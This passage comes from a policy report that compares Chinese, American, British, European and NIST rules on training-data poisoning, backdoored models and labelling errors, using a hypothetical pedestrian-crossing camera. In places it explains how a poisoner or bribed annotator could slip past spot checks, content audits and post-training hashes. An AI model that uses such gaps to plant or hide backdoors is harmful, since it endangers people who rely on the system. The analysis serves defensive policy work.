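Two national standards fill in the detail. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and China's standards administration issued both in April 2025, and they took effect on 1 November that year. SAMR's GB/T 45674, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Security Specification* (2025), is mainly for the organisation that runs the labelling. SAMR's GB/T 45652, *Security Specification for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training and Fine-tuning Data* (2025), is for the provider of the AI service. The "T" in their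 numbers marks them as recommended standards, and a commercial catalogue entry lists the annotation standard as recommended. Much of their text uses "shall", but the word marks what a company must do to conform to the standard rather than a legal requirement.

A recommended standard can still matter in practice. Providers whose services could shape public opinion must carry out security assessments and file their algorithms with the authorities. A companion standard supports that filing and refers to GB/T 45674 and GB/T 45652 on annotation and training data. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the companion standard as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). CSET said it is unclear how enforceable the standard's stricter measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese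 AI companies.

The annotation standard lists data poisoning as a risk it addresses. It bars the same person from both labelling and reviewing a task, and an arbitrator settles disagreements between annotators. The labelling organisation must keep activity logs and cut off the access of people who leave. For every correction, it must record the old and new labels, who made each, and when. Investigators could use these records to trace a bribed annotator.

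The standards distinguish functional labels, which are used to train a model to do a task, from safety labels, which are used to train it to give acceptable answers.

| What the standards check | Threshold | Status within the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Functional labels | A manual spot check of every batch, with no sample size; relabelling of inaccurate items | Required |
| Safety labels | A reviewer's approval for each one; the whole batch void if over 5% fail | Required |
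| Amount of safety labelling | At least 3% of all labels, and 200 for each type of risk | Recommended |
| Each source of training data | No more than 5% illegal or harmful content | Required |
| The training set as a whole | At least 96% of a manual sample of 4,000 items free of listed risks, and 98% of a 10% sample checked by software | Required |
| Poisoned data | Detection, then repair or removal | Recommended, and optional in the evaluation |

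The missing sample size for functional labels is a serious gap. If a bribed annotator has flipped 0.3% of the labels in a batch and the reviewer checks 100 at random, the chance of finding even one is:

1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

Checking 1,000 raises this to 95%. But at the error rate that Northcutt and colleagues found in test sets, the reviewer would also find about 33 ordinary mistakes, and would have little reason to treat three of the errors as an attack. Under the standard, the organisation would correct them all and carry on. The standard also doesn't require any measure of agreement between annotators.

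### Security as control of content

CSET's translators note that *anquan*, the Chinese word in both titles, covers protection against accidents as well as attacks. In these standards it also covers political control. CSET writes in its introduction to *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications (Draft for Feedback)*, the earlier draft of GB/T 45674, that the draft's idea of security includes physical safety and preventing disinformation, but also censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. The final version ties its safety labels to the companion standard's list of risks. In one of its milder examples, a user asks how to download pirated software, and the correct safety label is a refusal that cites copyright law.

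In August 2025, the Ministry of State Security similarly warned of training data polluted by false information, fabricated narratives and biased viewpoints (Zou, *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*, 2025).

This emphasis explains the thresholds. A company fails the evaluation if its training data contains too much illegal or harmful content. The training data standard accurately describes poisoning, including attacks that add large numbers of wrong labels to degrade a model, but a company can pass without checking for it. A backdoor hidden in harmless-looking text would get through the content checks no matter how many items an inspector read.

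Some of the required measures would still help against attackers. Providers must record the web address or supplier of outside data, keep training batches separate and traceable, and assess whether the data is authentic. When they train on another model's output, they must record which model and version produced it, although this record will be wrong if annotators secretly used a model.

One binding Chinese text does require protection against poisoning, but it applies only to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as virtual companions. The measures took effect on 15 July 2026, as Chen reported in *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026). Under Article 11, in a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), providers must clean and annotate training data according to state rules and prevent poisoning and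 tampering. When they launch a service, they must also submit a security assessment that covers their handling of training data. If no other law sets the penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The maximum rises to 200,000 yuan, a little under $30,000, if the violation harms someone's life or health.

### Case C under the Chinese rules

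The crossing camera falls outside all of these rules. The 2023 measures apply to services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China, and the camera only detects people. The two standards also cover only generative AI. An annex to the annotation standard lists tagging people in images as an example of annotation work, so the same tagging job could fall under the standard if a contractor did it for an image generator but not for a traffic camera.

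If the annotation standard did apply, it would probably catch many of the mistakes hurried staff made, because someone else would have to review their work. It would be weaker against bribery, because an arbitrator steps in only when people disagree, and the annotator and reviewer would not disagree if both were bribed. The standard also calls for a randomly chosen checker who did not work on the batch. This makes collusion harder, but the checker may still be a colleague at the same firm. These steps would not correct instructions that left out wheelchair users unless a checker questioned the instructions.

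Voluntary texts come closer to covering the camera. The draft *Data Annotation Compliance Guide for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the industry association CECC, applies to all AI annotation in China. It refers to GB/T 42755, a general standard for labelling machine-learning data that is also voluntary. A city buying the cameras could require compliance with either text in its contract. The maker would then have a duty to the city, but not to the injured woman, to check its labels.

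## What secure-by-design guidance asks

American and British agencies have dealt with training data mainly by issuing advice. Their general secure-by-design guidance contains little on the subject that a camera maker could use. Their AI guidance contains more, and a European standard developed from one of the AI documents words part of its advice as requirements.

### The white paper and the pledge

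CISA's definition of secure by design is about stopping attackers from gaining access. Case A, in which an intruder alters the camera maker's images, mostly fits, but the definition concerns the products a company sells, and the intruder broke into the company's own storage. Case B does not fit because the attacker only puts images on public pages.

The white paper, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Overview* reproduces, also advises makers to draw up a threat model, an analysis of who might attack the product and how. A careful camera maker would include data poisoning. But the paper's sample techniques, such as memory-safe programming languages and better management of cryptographic keys, are for code. Its recommendation of "sanitizing" input applies to what users type into a finished product, not to the data a model learns from.

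In May 2024 CISA launched a pledge in which software makers promise to work towards seven goals for a year. None of the goals mentions training data, though a few could indirectly help protect it.

| Goal in the pledge | Could it help with a poisoned model? |
|---|---|
| Wider use of multi-factor authentication | No, it protects customers' accounts |
| Fewer default passwords | No |
| Fewer vulnerabilities of at least one whole class | In principle, since the maker picks the class, but the examples are all coding errors |
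| More customers installing security patches | Only after the maker has found the poison and retrained the model |
| A policy that lets outsiders test products and report flaws | Yes, if a researcher happens to discover a trigger |
| Accurate public records of vulnerabilities | Only if the maker treats the poisoned model as a vulnerability |
| Logs that help customers detect intrusions | No, the intruder in case A was in the maker's systems |

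The pledge covers enterprise software, so it excludes physical products such as the crossing camera unless the maker volunteers to include them. Signers decide how to show their progress, and for several goals a blog post is enough. CISA states that it "does not enforce nor verify adherence". It collects the companies' own accounts in its *Secure by Design Progress Reports*, with a disclaimer that it endorses none of them.

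According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA first planned firmer commitments for the pledge, but industry executives pushed back. Companies worried that the agency was in effect trying to regulate software security. More than 250 companies had signed the softer version by April 2025. In March 2025 BSA, a large software trade group, asked the White House to end "quasi-regulatory actions in cybersecurity", without mentioning the programme by name.

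### The programme since 2025

Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who ran the programme, announced in April 2025 that they were taking the Trump administration's resignation offer. A third senior adviser, Jack Cable, had left at the end of the Biden administration. CISA's acting director said its approach would "evolve" but that the agency remained committed to the principles. One person familiar with the programme told Cybersecurity Dive that CISA might keep the pledge but deprive it of resources.

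Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025) reports that a leaked memo indicated CISA would stop supporting the CVE Program, the catalogue of software vulnerabilities that one of the pledge's goals depends on. CISA reversed course within hours.

The programme survived, but CISA has far fewer people to run it. It still had a manager in June 2025, Kirk Lawrence, who compared adopting its principles to "locking the front door", according to Washington Technology's *Secure by Design is just the start, CISA official says* (2025). That December, CISA's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) still listed it among the agency's initiatives. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* reported that CISA had lost roughly a third of its workforce since the start of 2025 and had not replaced its chief AI officer. Its acting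 director has since told staff that the agency plans to hire more than 300 people. Geller (2026), in *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*, described the agency in October as still recovering from the cuts.

The remaining secure-by-design effort focuses on code. In August 2026, CISA published a review of the vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited in the previous two fiscal years. Zorz reported that 41.5% of the entries in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities belong to types of flaw that have ranked among the 25 most dangerous nearly every year since 2019. The review highlights coding errors, such as poor input validation and memory mistakes.

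Lord and Zabierek have kept the same focus since leaving. In November 2026 they launched a nonprofit, which *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* (Zabierek and Lord, 2026) describes as a way to measure software security and change the incentives behind it. The first two projects they present are an audio documentary about memory errors and a proposal for better vulnerability records.

This priority is defensible, because criminals exploit such flaws every day and few poisoning attacks have been confirmed. But CISA's catalogue lists known flaws in particular products, so a poisoned dataset would probably never get an entry. The lack of such entries is therefore weak evidence of how common poisoning is.

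### The 2023 guidelines for AI developers

In November 2023, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), CISA and partner agencies published guidelines for secure AI system development. The guidelines, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) also published, adopt the white paper's three principles and add advice specific to machine learning.

The most important passage in the guidelines is about who is responsible for security. An AI product often contains models and data from several companies. According to the guidelines, users typically lack the visibility or expertise to judge the risks, and "users" includes any company that builds another firm's AI into its own product. Providers should therefore take responsibility for the security of everyone further down the supply chain. If a provider cannot remove a risk, it should tell users what they are accepting. If the camera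 maker bought a general image model and fine-tuned it, the model's developer would be expected to take responsibility for the maker's security, and the maker for the city's.

The guidelines tell providers to apply "appropriate checks and sanitisation" to data, including when they feed users' responses back into a model, "recognising that training data defines system behaviour". This is the main reason rules for code may not be enough. However, the guidelines let providers decide which checks are appropriate.

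Providers should also document the sources of their training data, including fine-tuning data and human feedback. Of the data clauses, this one comes closest to covering labels, because human feedback includes preference ratings. A provider could comply by recording which contractor supplied the ratings, without checking whether any were right.

The guidance asks providers to compute and share hashes of their datasets and model files "as soon as the model is trained". Customers can then confirm that they have received the genuine files. But hashes computed at that point can't reveal earlier tampering. If the intruder in case A altered the images before training, the maker would hash the altered images.

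Under another clause, companies should scan models obtained from outside the company and open them in an isolated environment, as they would untrusted code. This is meant to protect against model files that run an attacker's commands on the computer that loads them. A scan for hidden commands would not find a learned backdoor, because that backdoor consists only of unusual weight values.

The most useful advice for the woman on the crossing is that providers should restrict the actions an AI component can trigger, using "non-AI fail-safes if necessary". A motion sensor on the crossing would be one such fail-safe. The guidelines also say to treat security risks as critical where a compromise could cause physical damage, as it could at a crossing.

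### The AI Data Security sheet

The May 2025 sheet from the NSA and its partners is much more specific about data. It recommends a provenance database where users can add entries but nobody can change old ones unnoticed. It also advises organisations to sign each dataset when it arrives and to check the database's certificate before every training run. If the check fails, they should abort the training and audit the whole database. These steps fix the timing problem in the 2023 guidelines, and in case A they would probably stop the altered images from reaching the model.

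For data from the open web, the agencies suggest relying on agreement between sources. A developer might accept an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so an attacker would have to plant it on all of them. This would make the attack in case B much harder to carry out. It would also discard most photographs that appear in only one place, and a pedestrian detector needs plenty of unusual street scenes.

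The sheet mentions labelling only in passing, in a sentence that recommends carefully analysing, labelling, sanitising and protecting data. But its advice on signatures could help with labels. The agencies want organisations to sign the data they use for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and whoever revises a dataset to sign the revision. If the camera maker's contractor signed each label as a revision, investigators in case C could find out who had tagged the pedestrians as background, although the signatures would not reveal that the tags were wrong.

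The guidance's main weakness is that it is written chiefly for organisations that use AI, such as defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. Some passages address developers, and one states that those who train and fine-tune models must deal with poisoning. But another makes it "incumbent on organizations to ensure malicious or inaccurate material is not present" in data they use. The guidance tells organisations that lack the resources to check to avoid web-crawled datasets for now.

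A company that trains its own models can act on this, but the city that bought the crossing camera can't, because it never had the images. It can do little more than ask the maker for a certificate that the data contained nothing known to be compromised. The 2023 guidelines had said that providers should carry the responsibility because users lack visibility, and the same American, British and Australian security agencies back both texts.

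### The UK Code and the European standard

The UK government published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. It gave data poisoning as one reason AI needed a separate code from other software. Ministers intended the code from the start to be the basis for a standard from ETSI, a European standards body. ETSI published a first version in April 2025 and the full European standard, EN 304 223, that December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

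The ETSI standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) uses "shall" for what a company must do to conform, as the Chinese standards do, and "should" for recommendations. Claiming conformity is voluntary. A European standard gains special weight under EU product law only once the EU cites it in its Official Journal.

ETSI requires developers to document how they obtained data from public sources, where it came from and how they used it in the model, because "discovery of poisoned data is likely to occur after training (if at all)". Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), a law firm's summary of the UK Code, lists the same task, again for developers alone.

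Unusually, the provision assumes that prevention will often fail. Suppose a researcher discovers, some months after the accident in case B, that someone bought an expired photography website in March and filled it with altered street scenes. A camera maker with good records can look up every image it downloaded from that address after March, retrain the model without them, and send the city a corrected version. A maker without those records might not be able to tell whether it was affected.

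To do this, the maker needs the web address of each page and the date it collected the data, but the standard only recommends recording these. A maker that wrote "photographs from public websites, collected by our own software and used to train the pedestrian detector" could argue that it had met the "shall" requirement. Changing "should" to "shall" in one sentence would make the provision much stronger and add little work, since software that collects web pages can record addresses and dates automatically.

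ETSI softened other provisions in the same way. It requires developers to analyse threats to their systems ("shall") but only recommends that the analysis cover data poisoning ("should"). It requires due diligence on outside companies, which would include a labelling contractor, but only recommends making sure that the contractor follows the standard. It requires developers to test every model for security before release but only recommends that they bring in independent testers.

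Some of the firm requirements are broad. Developers shall protect training data against unauthorised access, which deals with case A. They shall also design AI systems to withstand "adversarial AI attacks", and the standard defines data poisoning as a type of adversarial attack. Read literally, this requires a camera to keep working after someone has poisoned its training data. No test could establish that for every possible poison, and the standard states that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls their operators apply. An assessor would probably accept evidence that the maker had considered the problem and added safeguards.

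The ETSI standard has no separate provision on annotation. It mentions labels only in its definition of training, as the "labelled data" that a model learns from. But developers must apply "checks and sanitisation" to data, and ETSI defines sanitisation as cleaning and validating data to remove "errors, inconsistencies and malicious content". A pedestrian tagged as background is an error, so on this reading the standard covers case C even if the contractor's staff were only rushing. The labelling firm might have to act too, because the same provision applies to "data custodians", which include any business that controls the integrity of data for an AI model.

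This reading fits the wording, but ETSI probably had attackers in mind. Its text does not mention second reviewers, sample sizes or instructions to annotators, all of which the Chinese standards at least touch on. A maker that ran a program to delete duplicate and unreadable images could say it had sanitised its data.

The guidance barely covers the injured woman. ETSI has a category called "affected entities", which it defines, despite the name, as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems. If she belongs to this category, ETSI recommends, but does not require, that the maker and the city support her during and after a "cyber security incident". Case C may not involve such an incident.

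### NIST's practices, overlays and profile

Of NIST's several texts in this area, only Special Publication 800-218A is finished. It adapts NIST's general advice on secure software development to generative AI and other large models, and it identifies the security-critical parts of a model and good practices for protecting them. These practices include checking data for signs of poisoning and tampering before using it for training, and recording where the data came from when this is known. They also cover the data that developers use to align a model with people's wishes, which would include preference ratings. The publication is not mainly about small image detectors like the one in the crossing camera.

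NIST is also writing control overlays for AI systems. Its SP 800-53 catalogue lists hundreds of security controls for organisations. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a selection of controls for a particular situation, with added guidance on applying them. The project is now called Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems. According to its NIST page, the overlays will address specific components, including training and test data.

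NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) outlines a separate volume for each type of use. The crossing camera would belong in the volume on predictive AI, which covers organisations that use or fine-tune such models. NIST planned to release that volume for comment by mid-2026, together with a general introduction. The volume for AI developers, who have the most control over training data, was to come later. NIST hopes to finish the series in 2027, "pending available resources".

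Even then the overlays will be optional. NIST invites organisations to adopt "as many – or as few – suggestions as apply" to their situation. That makes sense for a catalogue whose readers range from hospitals to AI laboratories, but it also lets an organisation use the overlays and leave out everything about training data.

The third piece is the Cyber AI Profile, a draft that applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* explains that the overlays are meant to complement the profile with more detailed instructions. The profile helps organisations set priorities, so it has less to do with labelling individual images than the other NIST texts do.

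### The clauses side by side

The 2023 guidelines, the data sheet and the ETSI standard overlap a good deal. Their requests concern the state of the data or the model (results), the steps a company takes (processes) or the evidence it keeps (records).

| Subject | 2023 guidelines | AI Data Security sheet | EN 304 223 | Kind of request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of data | Document the sources | Trace origins and log every change | Shall document how public data was obtained; should record address and date | Record |
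| Hashes and signatures | Hash datasets and models after training | Sign data on arrival and after each revision | Shall publish hashes of model components supplied to others | Record |
| Search for poison | "Appropriate" checks | Anomaly detection and filtering before training | Shall check and sanitise; should include poisoning in the threat model | Process |
| Suppliers | Same standards as for software suppliers | Certificate of no known compromised data | Shall carry out due diligence; should ensure they follow the standard | Process, or a record for certificates |
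| Freedom from poison or its effects | None | Verify "as much as possible" that data is clean | Shall design systems to withstand attacks | Result, with no test for it |
| Labels | Record the source of human feedback | Label carefully; sign feedback data | Errors removed as part of sanitisation, on a broad reading | Mostly a record |

The agencies' requests are less precise the more directly they concern the soundness of the data. The agencies specify exactly how to sign a file, but use terms such as "appropriate" and "as much as possible" when they address whether its contents are fit for training. This partly reflects the limits of what anyone knows how to test. A company could therefore follow the most precise advice in every column and still train its camera on the mislabelled images in case C.

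The four questions from the start of the report give a similar picture.

| Text | Cases it reaches | Whom it addresses | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| White paper and pledge | A, loosely | Software makers | The companies' own progress reports |
| 2023 guidelines | A and B | Providers of AI systems | Hashes and documentation, if the provider shares them |
| AI Data Security sheet | A and B; C in its advice against inaccurate data | Mainly organisations that use AI | Signatures and suppliers' certificates |
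| UK Code and EN 304 223 | A and B; C on a broad reading | Developers, operators and data custodians | Records of public data, due diligence and testing |
| NIST SP 800-218A | A and B | Mainly developers of large models | Records of origin and of checks on data |
| NIST overlays and profile | Depends on the controls chosen | Users first, developers later | Whether the organisation applies the controls it chose |

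All of these texts fail on the fourth question, what follows from breach, because they set no penalty for a company that ignores them. EN 304 223 comes closest to a duty, since its "shall" provisions name a responsible party and ETSI has published a companion document on how to assess conformity. An assessor could examine the camera maker's records and refuse to confirm conformity, but the maker could still sell the camera.

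### Should the guidance stay voluntary?

Voluntary guidance is quick and suits a government that doesn't want to legislate. The UK Code became a full European standard in just over ten months. Stevens & Bolton's *Government publishes Code of Practice for Cyber Security of AI* (2025) describes the Code as part of a broader British policy of fostering innovation while keeping security out of restrictive legislation.

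A better argument is that the science is unsettled. Within months of the data sheet's publication, experiments by Souly and colleagues cast doubt on its advice to outnumber poisoned examples with clean ones. If a legislature had turned that advice into law, companies might now be spending money on a defence that hardly works, and regulators would be enforcing the requirement. The agencies can correct guidance in a few weeks.

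Guidance can also lay the groundwork for law. Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* (2023) reported that observers saw CISA's principles as a first step in the Biden administration's push to make software makers liable for vulnerabilities. That administration has left office, but a later government could still use the guidance.

In an article on its website, CISA credits the secure-by-design programme with tangible improvements in how manufacturers develop software. It compares the programme with car safety in the 1960s, when better designs such as seat belts saved more lives than responding to accidents. The comparison supports voluntary guidance less than it seems to, because American law made seat belts compulsory in new cars from 1968.

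The main objection to the pledge is that companies face no consequences for not taking part. CISA's figures on persistent coding flaws lend this some support. Programmers have known for decades how to prevent many of these errors, yet the errors persist despite years of advice. Zorz notes that the August 2026 review doesn't explain why the voluntary pledges have underdelivered. The figures don't isolate the pledge's effect, since it began only in 2024 and attackers often exploit flaws in much older software. Still, if persuasion works slowly on errors that programmers know how to prevent, it is unlikely to work faster on poisoned data, where the remedy is uncertain and customers can't see the problem.

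The pledge's history also suggests that voluntary commitments tend to shrink. CISA needed companies to sign, so the companies could bargain over the text. They would probably bargain down a pledge on training data too, and items that cost money, such as a second reviewer for labels, would be the easiest to remove.

Zabierek and Lord argue that because the industry rewards speed to market over customer safety, the burden of staying safe falls on the organisations and people least able to carry it. They are writing about ordinary software, where customers must install updates ever faster. The burden is worse with training data, because customers have no update to install until the maker has found the fault.

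CISA has responded to weak incentives with "secure by demand", in which buyers ask for security before they sign a contract. An October 2024 report by the agency's advisory committee, CISA (2024), considered the idea that the problem of unsafe software would start to resolve itself if every buyer made security a top criterion. The report also raised the concern that customers settle for "ineffective checkbox items". The questions Zorz lists for buyers to ask cover vulnerability classes, login methods, logs and a bill of materials. None is about training data, so a city could ask all of them and still buy the camera from case C. CISA staff have argued elsewhere, however, that an AI model's bill of materials should include its data.

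It is also unclear whether general principles are the right starting point for AI. In its *Response to CISA Request for Information on Secure by Design AI Software*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, accepted that the white paper was a workable foundation for traditional software but said that AI raised security considerations of its own.

Unsettled science is a persuasive argument against legally requiring filters, backdoor scans or limits on poisoned data, because such requirements could soon be out of date. It is a much weaker argument against requiring records such as hashes, web addresses and dates. That requirement would take little effort to follow, be easy to inspect and be unlikely to become obsolete, yet EN 304 223 still only recommends recording the address and date, using the word "should".

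## Whether an AI model is just software

Most of this guidance treats AI as software that needs a few extra precautions. In August 2023 Lai and Spring, then CISA's AI security lead and a senior technical adviser there, set out the reasoning behind that approach. Their argument comes down to four claims:

1. AI is a type of software.
2. All software must be secure by design.
3. AI developers should therefore apply existing security practices, with additions where AI differs, as it does in data management.
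4. Problems specific to AI matter mainly when the rest of the system is already secure.

Laws written for software need only small changes to cover training data if existing security practices carry over to AI models. Otherwise, a law could require every one of those practices and still leave training data unprotected.

### AI is software

An ordinary program has to load and run a model's weights, and that program has ordinary bugs. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, note that the existing system for recording software flaws easily handled a memory error in TensorFlow, a popular machine-learning library. Treating AI as software also removes an excuse for neglecting routine security work. Lai and Spring complain that AI engineers have put off this work, and they compare the result to debt on a high-interest credit card.

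An AI model is software, but that doesn't settle whether software security practices will work on it. Those practices rely on three properties of programs: a person wrote the instructions, another person can read them, and either can usually change one without disturbing the rest. A model's weights have none of these properties. Karpathy's comparison of datasets with source code suggests a better version of the claim, in which developers protect and review the dataset as they would code. Protecting the dataset is feasible, but reviewing it is much harder because a person who looks through a million street photographs can't tell what they will jointly teach the model.

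### Makers should carry the burden

The case for holding the maker responsible is stronger for AI than for ordinary software. A city that buys an AI camera can hire a security firm to attack the camera's login page, but the city never sees the training images.

But it is often unclear who the maker is. In *How does the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) apply to AI systems?*, Garberding (2026) describes a chain in which a start-up fine-tunes Meta's Llama 3.1 model and another company builds the result into a product, and asks which of the three should be responsible. Ordinary software has similar chains, but the start-up can't read Meta's training data the way a company can read the code of an open-source library it uses.

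Lai and Spring also rely on CISA's definition of secure by design, which is based on access. A camera with the careless labels of case C could meet that definition.

### Ordinary weaknesses come first

An attacker who can log in to the crossing camera with a default password has no reason to poison its training data. Lai and Spring point out that breaking into the underlying system also lets an attacker change a model's outputs. Securing that system first is sensible for a maker with a limited budget, and it is consistent with the small number of confirmed poisoning attacks.

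The advice works less well for training data because it compares two ways of attacking a finished system. Lai and Spring's example is a manipulated image that an attacker shows to a working model. A poisoner acts earlier, may affect every product trained on the same data, and in case B never touches a camera. Timing also matters, because a maker can add better login protection in a later update but can't go back and record when it downloaded an image. If it leaves training data until everything else is secure, the records it needs may no longer exist.

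Lai and Spring probably didn't mean the order to be so strict, since they also want developers to list their data now. The more important question is whether existing software practices carry over to AI models. A fair way to check is to look at four standard tools: bills of materials, vulnerability records, patches and tests.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a software product. When someone discovers a flaw in a library, each company can search its SBOMs to find which products use that library. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) also lists models and datasets.

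CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) covers software in general. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which includes CISA, published additional fields for AI in May. Ten of them describe datasets: name, description, content, identifier, hash, provenance, statistical properties, sensitivity, licence, and the software or earlier datasets used to make the dataset. The provenance field can include how the developer collected, cleaned and labelled the data. A camera maker could use it to record that a contractor labelled the images and a second firm reviewed them. The suggested contents don't include an error rate for the labels or the result of any search for poisoned data, and none of the fields is mandatory.

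The two dominant file formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes the dataset section that SPDX added in April 2024, which can record sources, suppliers, collection methods and known biases. *TAIBOM* (2025) argues that SPDX treats a dataset as a static outside file and that CycloneDX can't express what role each dataset played in training. It instead proposes a signed record of each dataset's hash, source address and access time, linked to the finished model. EN 304 223 recommends keeping the address and time but doesn't require it.

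Real AIBOMs contain far less. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran an automatic AIBOM generator on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

| Information in the generated AIBOM | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.14% |
| At least one dataset | 39.35% |
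| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.76% |
| A meaningful description of the model | 0.22% |
| Information about training | 0% |

Several fields were empty for every model, which probably reflects the generator's limits as well as developers' habits. The 39% figure for datasets may be too high. When Garberding used the same generator on Llama 3.1, it listed two datasets called "for" and "an", both of which would count in a test that only checks whether the field is filled in.

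Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, add that suppliers of many of the largest commercial models treat their training data as a trade secret, and propose that an AIBOM should record the missing information as a "known unknown". A camera maker choosing a model to build on could at least see which suppliers refused to disclose it. Friedman and Leiserson also accept that an AIBOM can't fully capture how a system behaves.

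Most of these failures come from immature practice. Developers could fill in the fields, and a law could override some of the secrecy. An AIBOM can't, even in principle, show how a model will behave, but ordinary SBOMs have the same limit, since a list of libraries doesn't show whether a program is safe. Ordinary software also contains many unlisted components. A more serious difference is that thousands of products share a software library's name and version number, so one warning reaches them all. Images that a maker scraped for itself have no shared name. If its AIBOM lists only "street photographs from the web", a warning about a particular site won't match that entry.

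### Vulnerability records

A list of components helps only if someone publishes which ones are vulnerable. The CVE Program does this for software by giving each publicly disclosed vulnerability an identifier, and Lai and Spring want the same for AI.

A poisoned model can, in principle, qualify as a vulnerability. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The organisations that assign identifiers must not base a decision solely on the fact that a product uses AI. Products that someone has modified to become malicious, for instance with a backdoor, "MAY" count, which leaves the decision to the assigner. Under another rule, evading detection shouldn't normally count unless the product is explicitly claimed to detect the pattern in question.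 This exception may have been meant for antivirus software, but a camera sold to detect pedestrians also meets it.

Case C is a poor fit. When hurried annotators mark pedestrians as background, the camera can fail without anyone exploiting anything, so an assigner would probably call the mislabeling a quality problem.

The assigner whose remit fits best, often the product's own supplier, gets the first chance to assign an identifier. A camera maker that belongs to the programme, for example, decides first whether its own camera is vulnerable. Once a flaw is public, a supervising organisation must decide instead if the maker refuses or stays silent for 72 hours. It could pass the case to another assigner with a suitable remit. HiddenLayer (2023), which sells security for AI models, announced in December that it had become an assigner.

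In practice, companies read the programme's scope more narrowly. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a model fooled by a manipulated image is working as designed, and that a CVE identifier would only restate a weakness that all models share. It allows one possible exception, for deliberate poisoning that puts a reproducible backdoor into particular weight files. NVIDIA has an interest here because it publishes models itself, but the distinction is reasonable because a customer can act on a warning that a specific file has a backdoor.

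OpenAI (2025) doesn't issue CVE identifiers for unsafe model behaviour and generally doesn't issue them for flaws on its own servers. According to minutes of the CVE Board (2025), a working group was drafting guidance that focused on prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in a model's input) and on bugs in loading model files. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* goes further and places backdoored models and poisoned datasets outside the CVE programme's traditional scope, which describes the programme's customary practice more accurately than its rules.

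CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page includes a useful record of a prompt injection flaw in GitLab, a platform for developers. The record lists the flaw's own identifier and the exact versions affected, so a customer can compare version numbers and update. The rules also allow an identifier for a flaw that has no fix, but then a customer can do little about the danger.

Spring and colleagues anticipated this difficulty in a 2020 paper, where they imagined assigning an identifier to a known weakness in gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a model's weights. The weakness scored the maximum of 10 on the usual severity scale, which they took as a sign that the scale didn't suit such flaws. They expected that no simple scan would find affected products, and thought owners might learn that their systems were vulnerable but have no remedy. They still liked the idea of assigning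 an identifier, because it would make AI researchers and security staff talk to each other.

Researchers who find a poisoned model may also have nowhere to report it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) reports that 64% of 264 AI vendors had a channel for reporting flaws, but only 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities. Even assigners of CVE identifiers who are willing to help are short of time. AI tools were finding so many software flaws that the assigners of last resort were under growing pressure, according to discussion at a July 2026 forum (CVE Program, 2026).

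The programme's rules already permit an identifier for a backdoor, so the problem there is immature practice. Honest labelling errors raise a problem of principle, because the programme defines a vulnerability by what an attacker can exploit.

### Patches

A programmer can often fix a coding error by changing a few lines, and AI is making this faster. The CVE Program's notes from the forum record a speaker from the bank Capital One discussing AI-generated fixes, about 80% of which needed no human changes. Learned behaviour has no such easy fix. Garberding gives rough times for four remedies, which look like this for a camera that misses anyone wearing a certain sticker:

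| Remedy | Time | Effect | On the crossing camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Hours | Filters the symptoms | Keep the lights red whenever the sticker appears |
| Fine-tuning | Days | Reduces the risk | Train further on correctly labelled people with stickers |
| Machine unlearning | Still research | Unclear | Adjust the weights to cancel the poisoned images |
| Full retraining | Weeks to months | Could work | Train a new model without the poisoned images |

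These times are for large models, and a developer could retrain a small pedestrian detector much faster. Retraining from scratch is the only one of the four options that is certain to remove the direct influence of the excluded data. But the developer has to find that data first. If an attacker planted 500 poisoned documents and the developer finds half of them, 250 remain, which is as many as Souly and colleagues needed.

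Retraining also changes behavior that had no fault. The new model starts from different random weights and may handle stickers better but rain worse, so the maker has to repeat all its tests.

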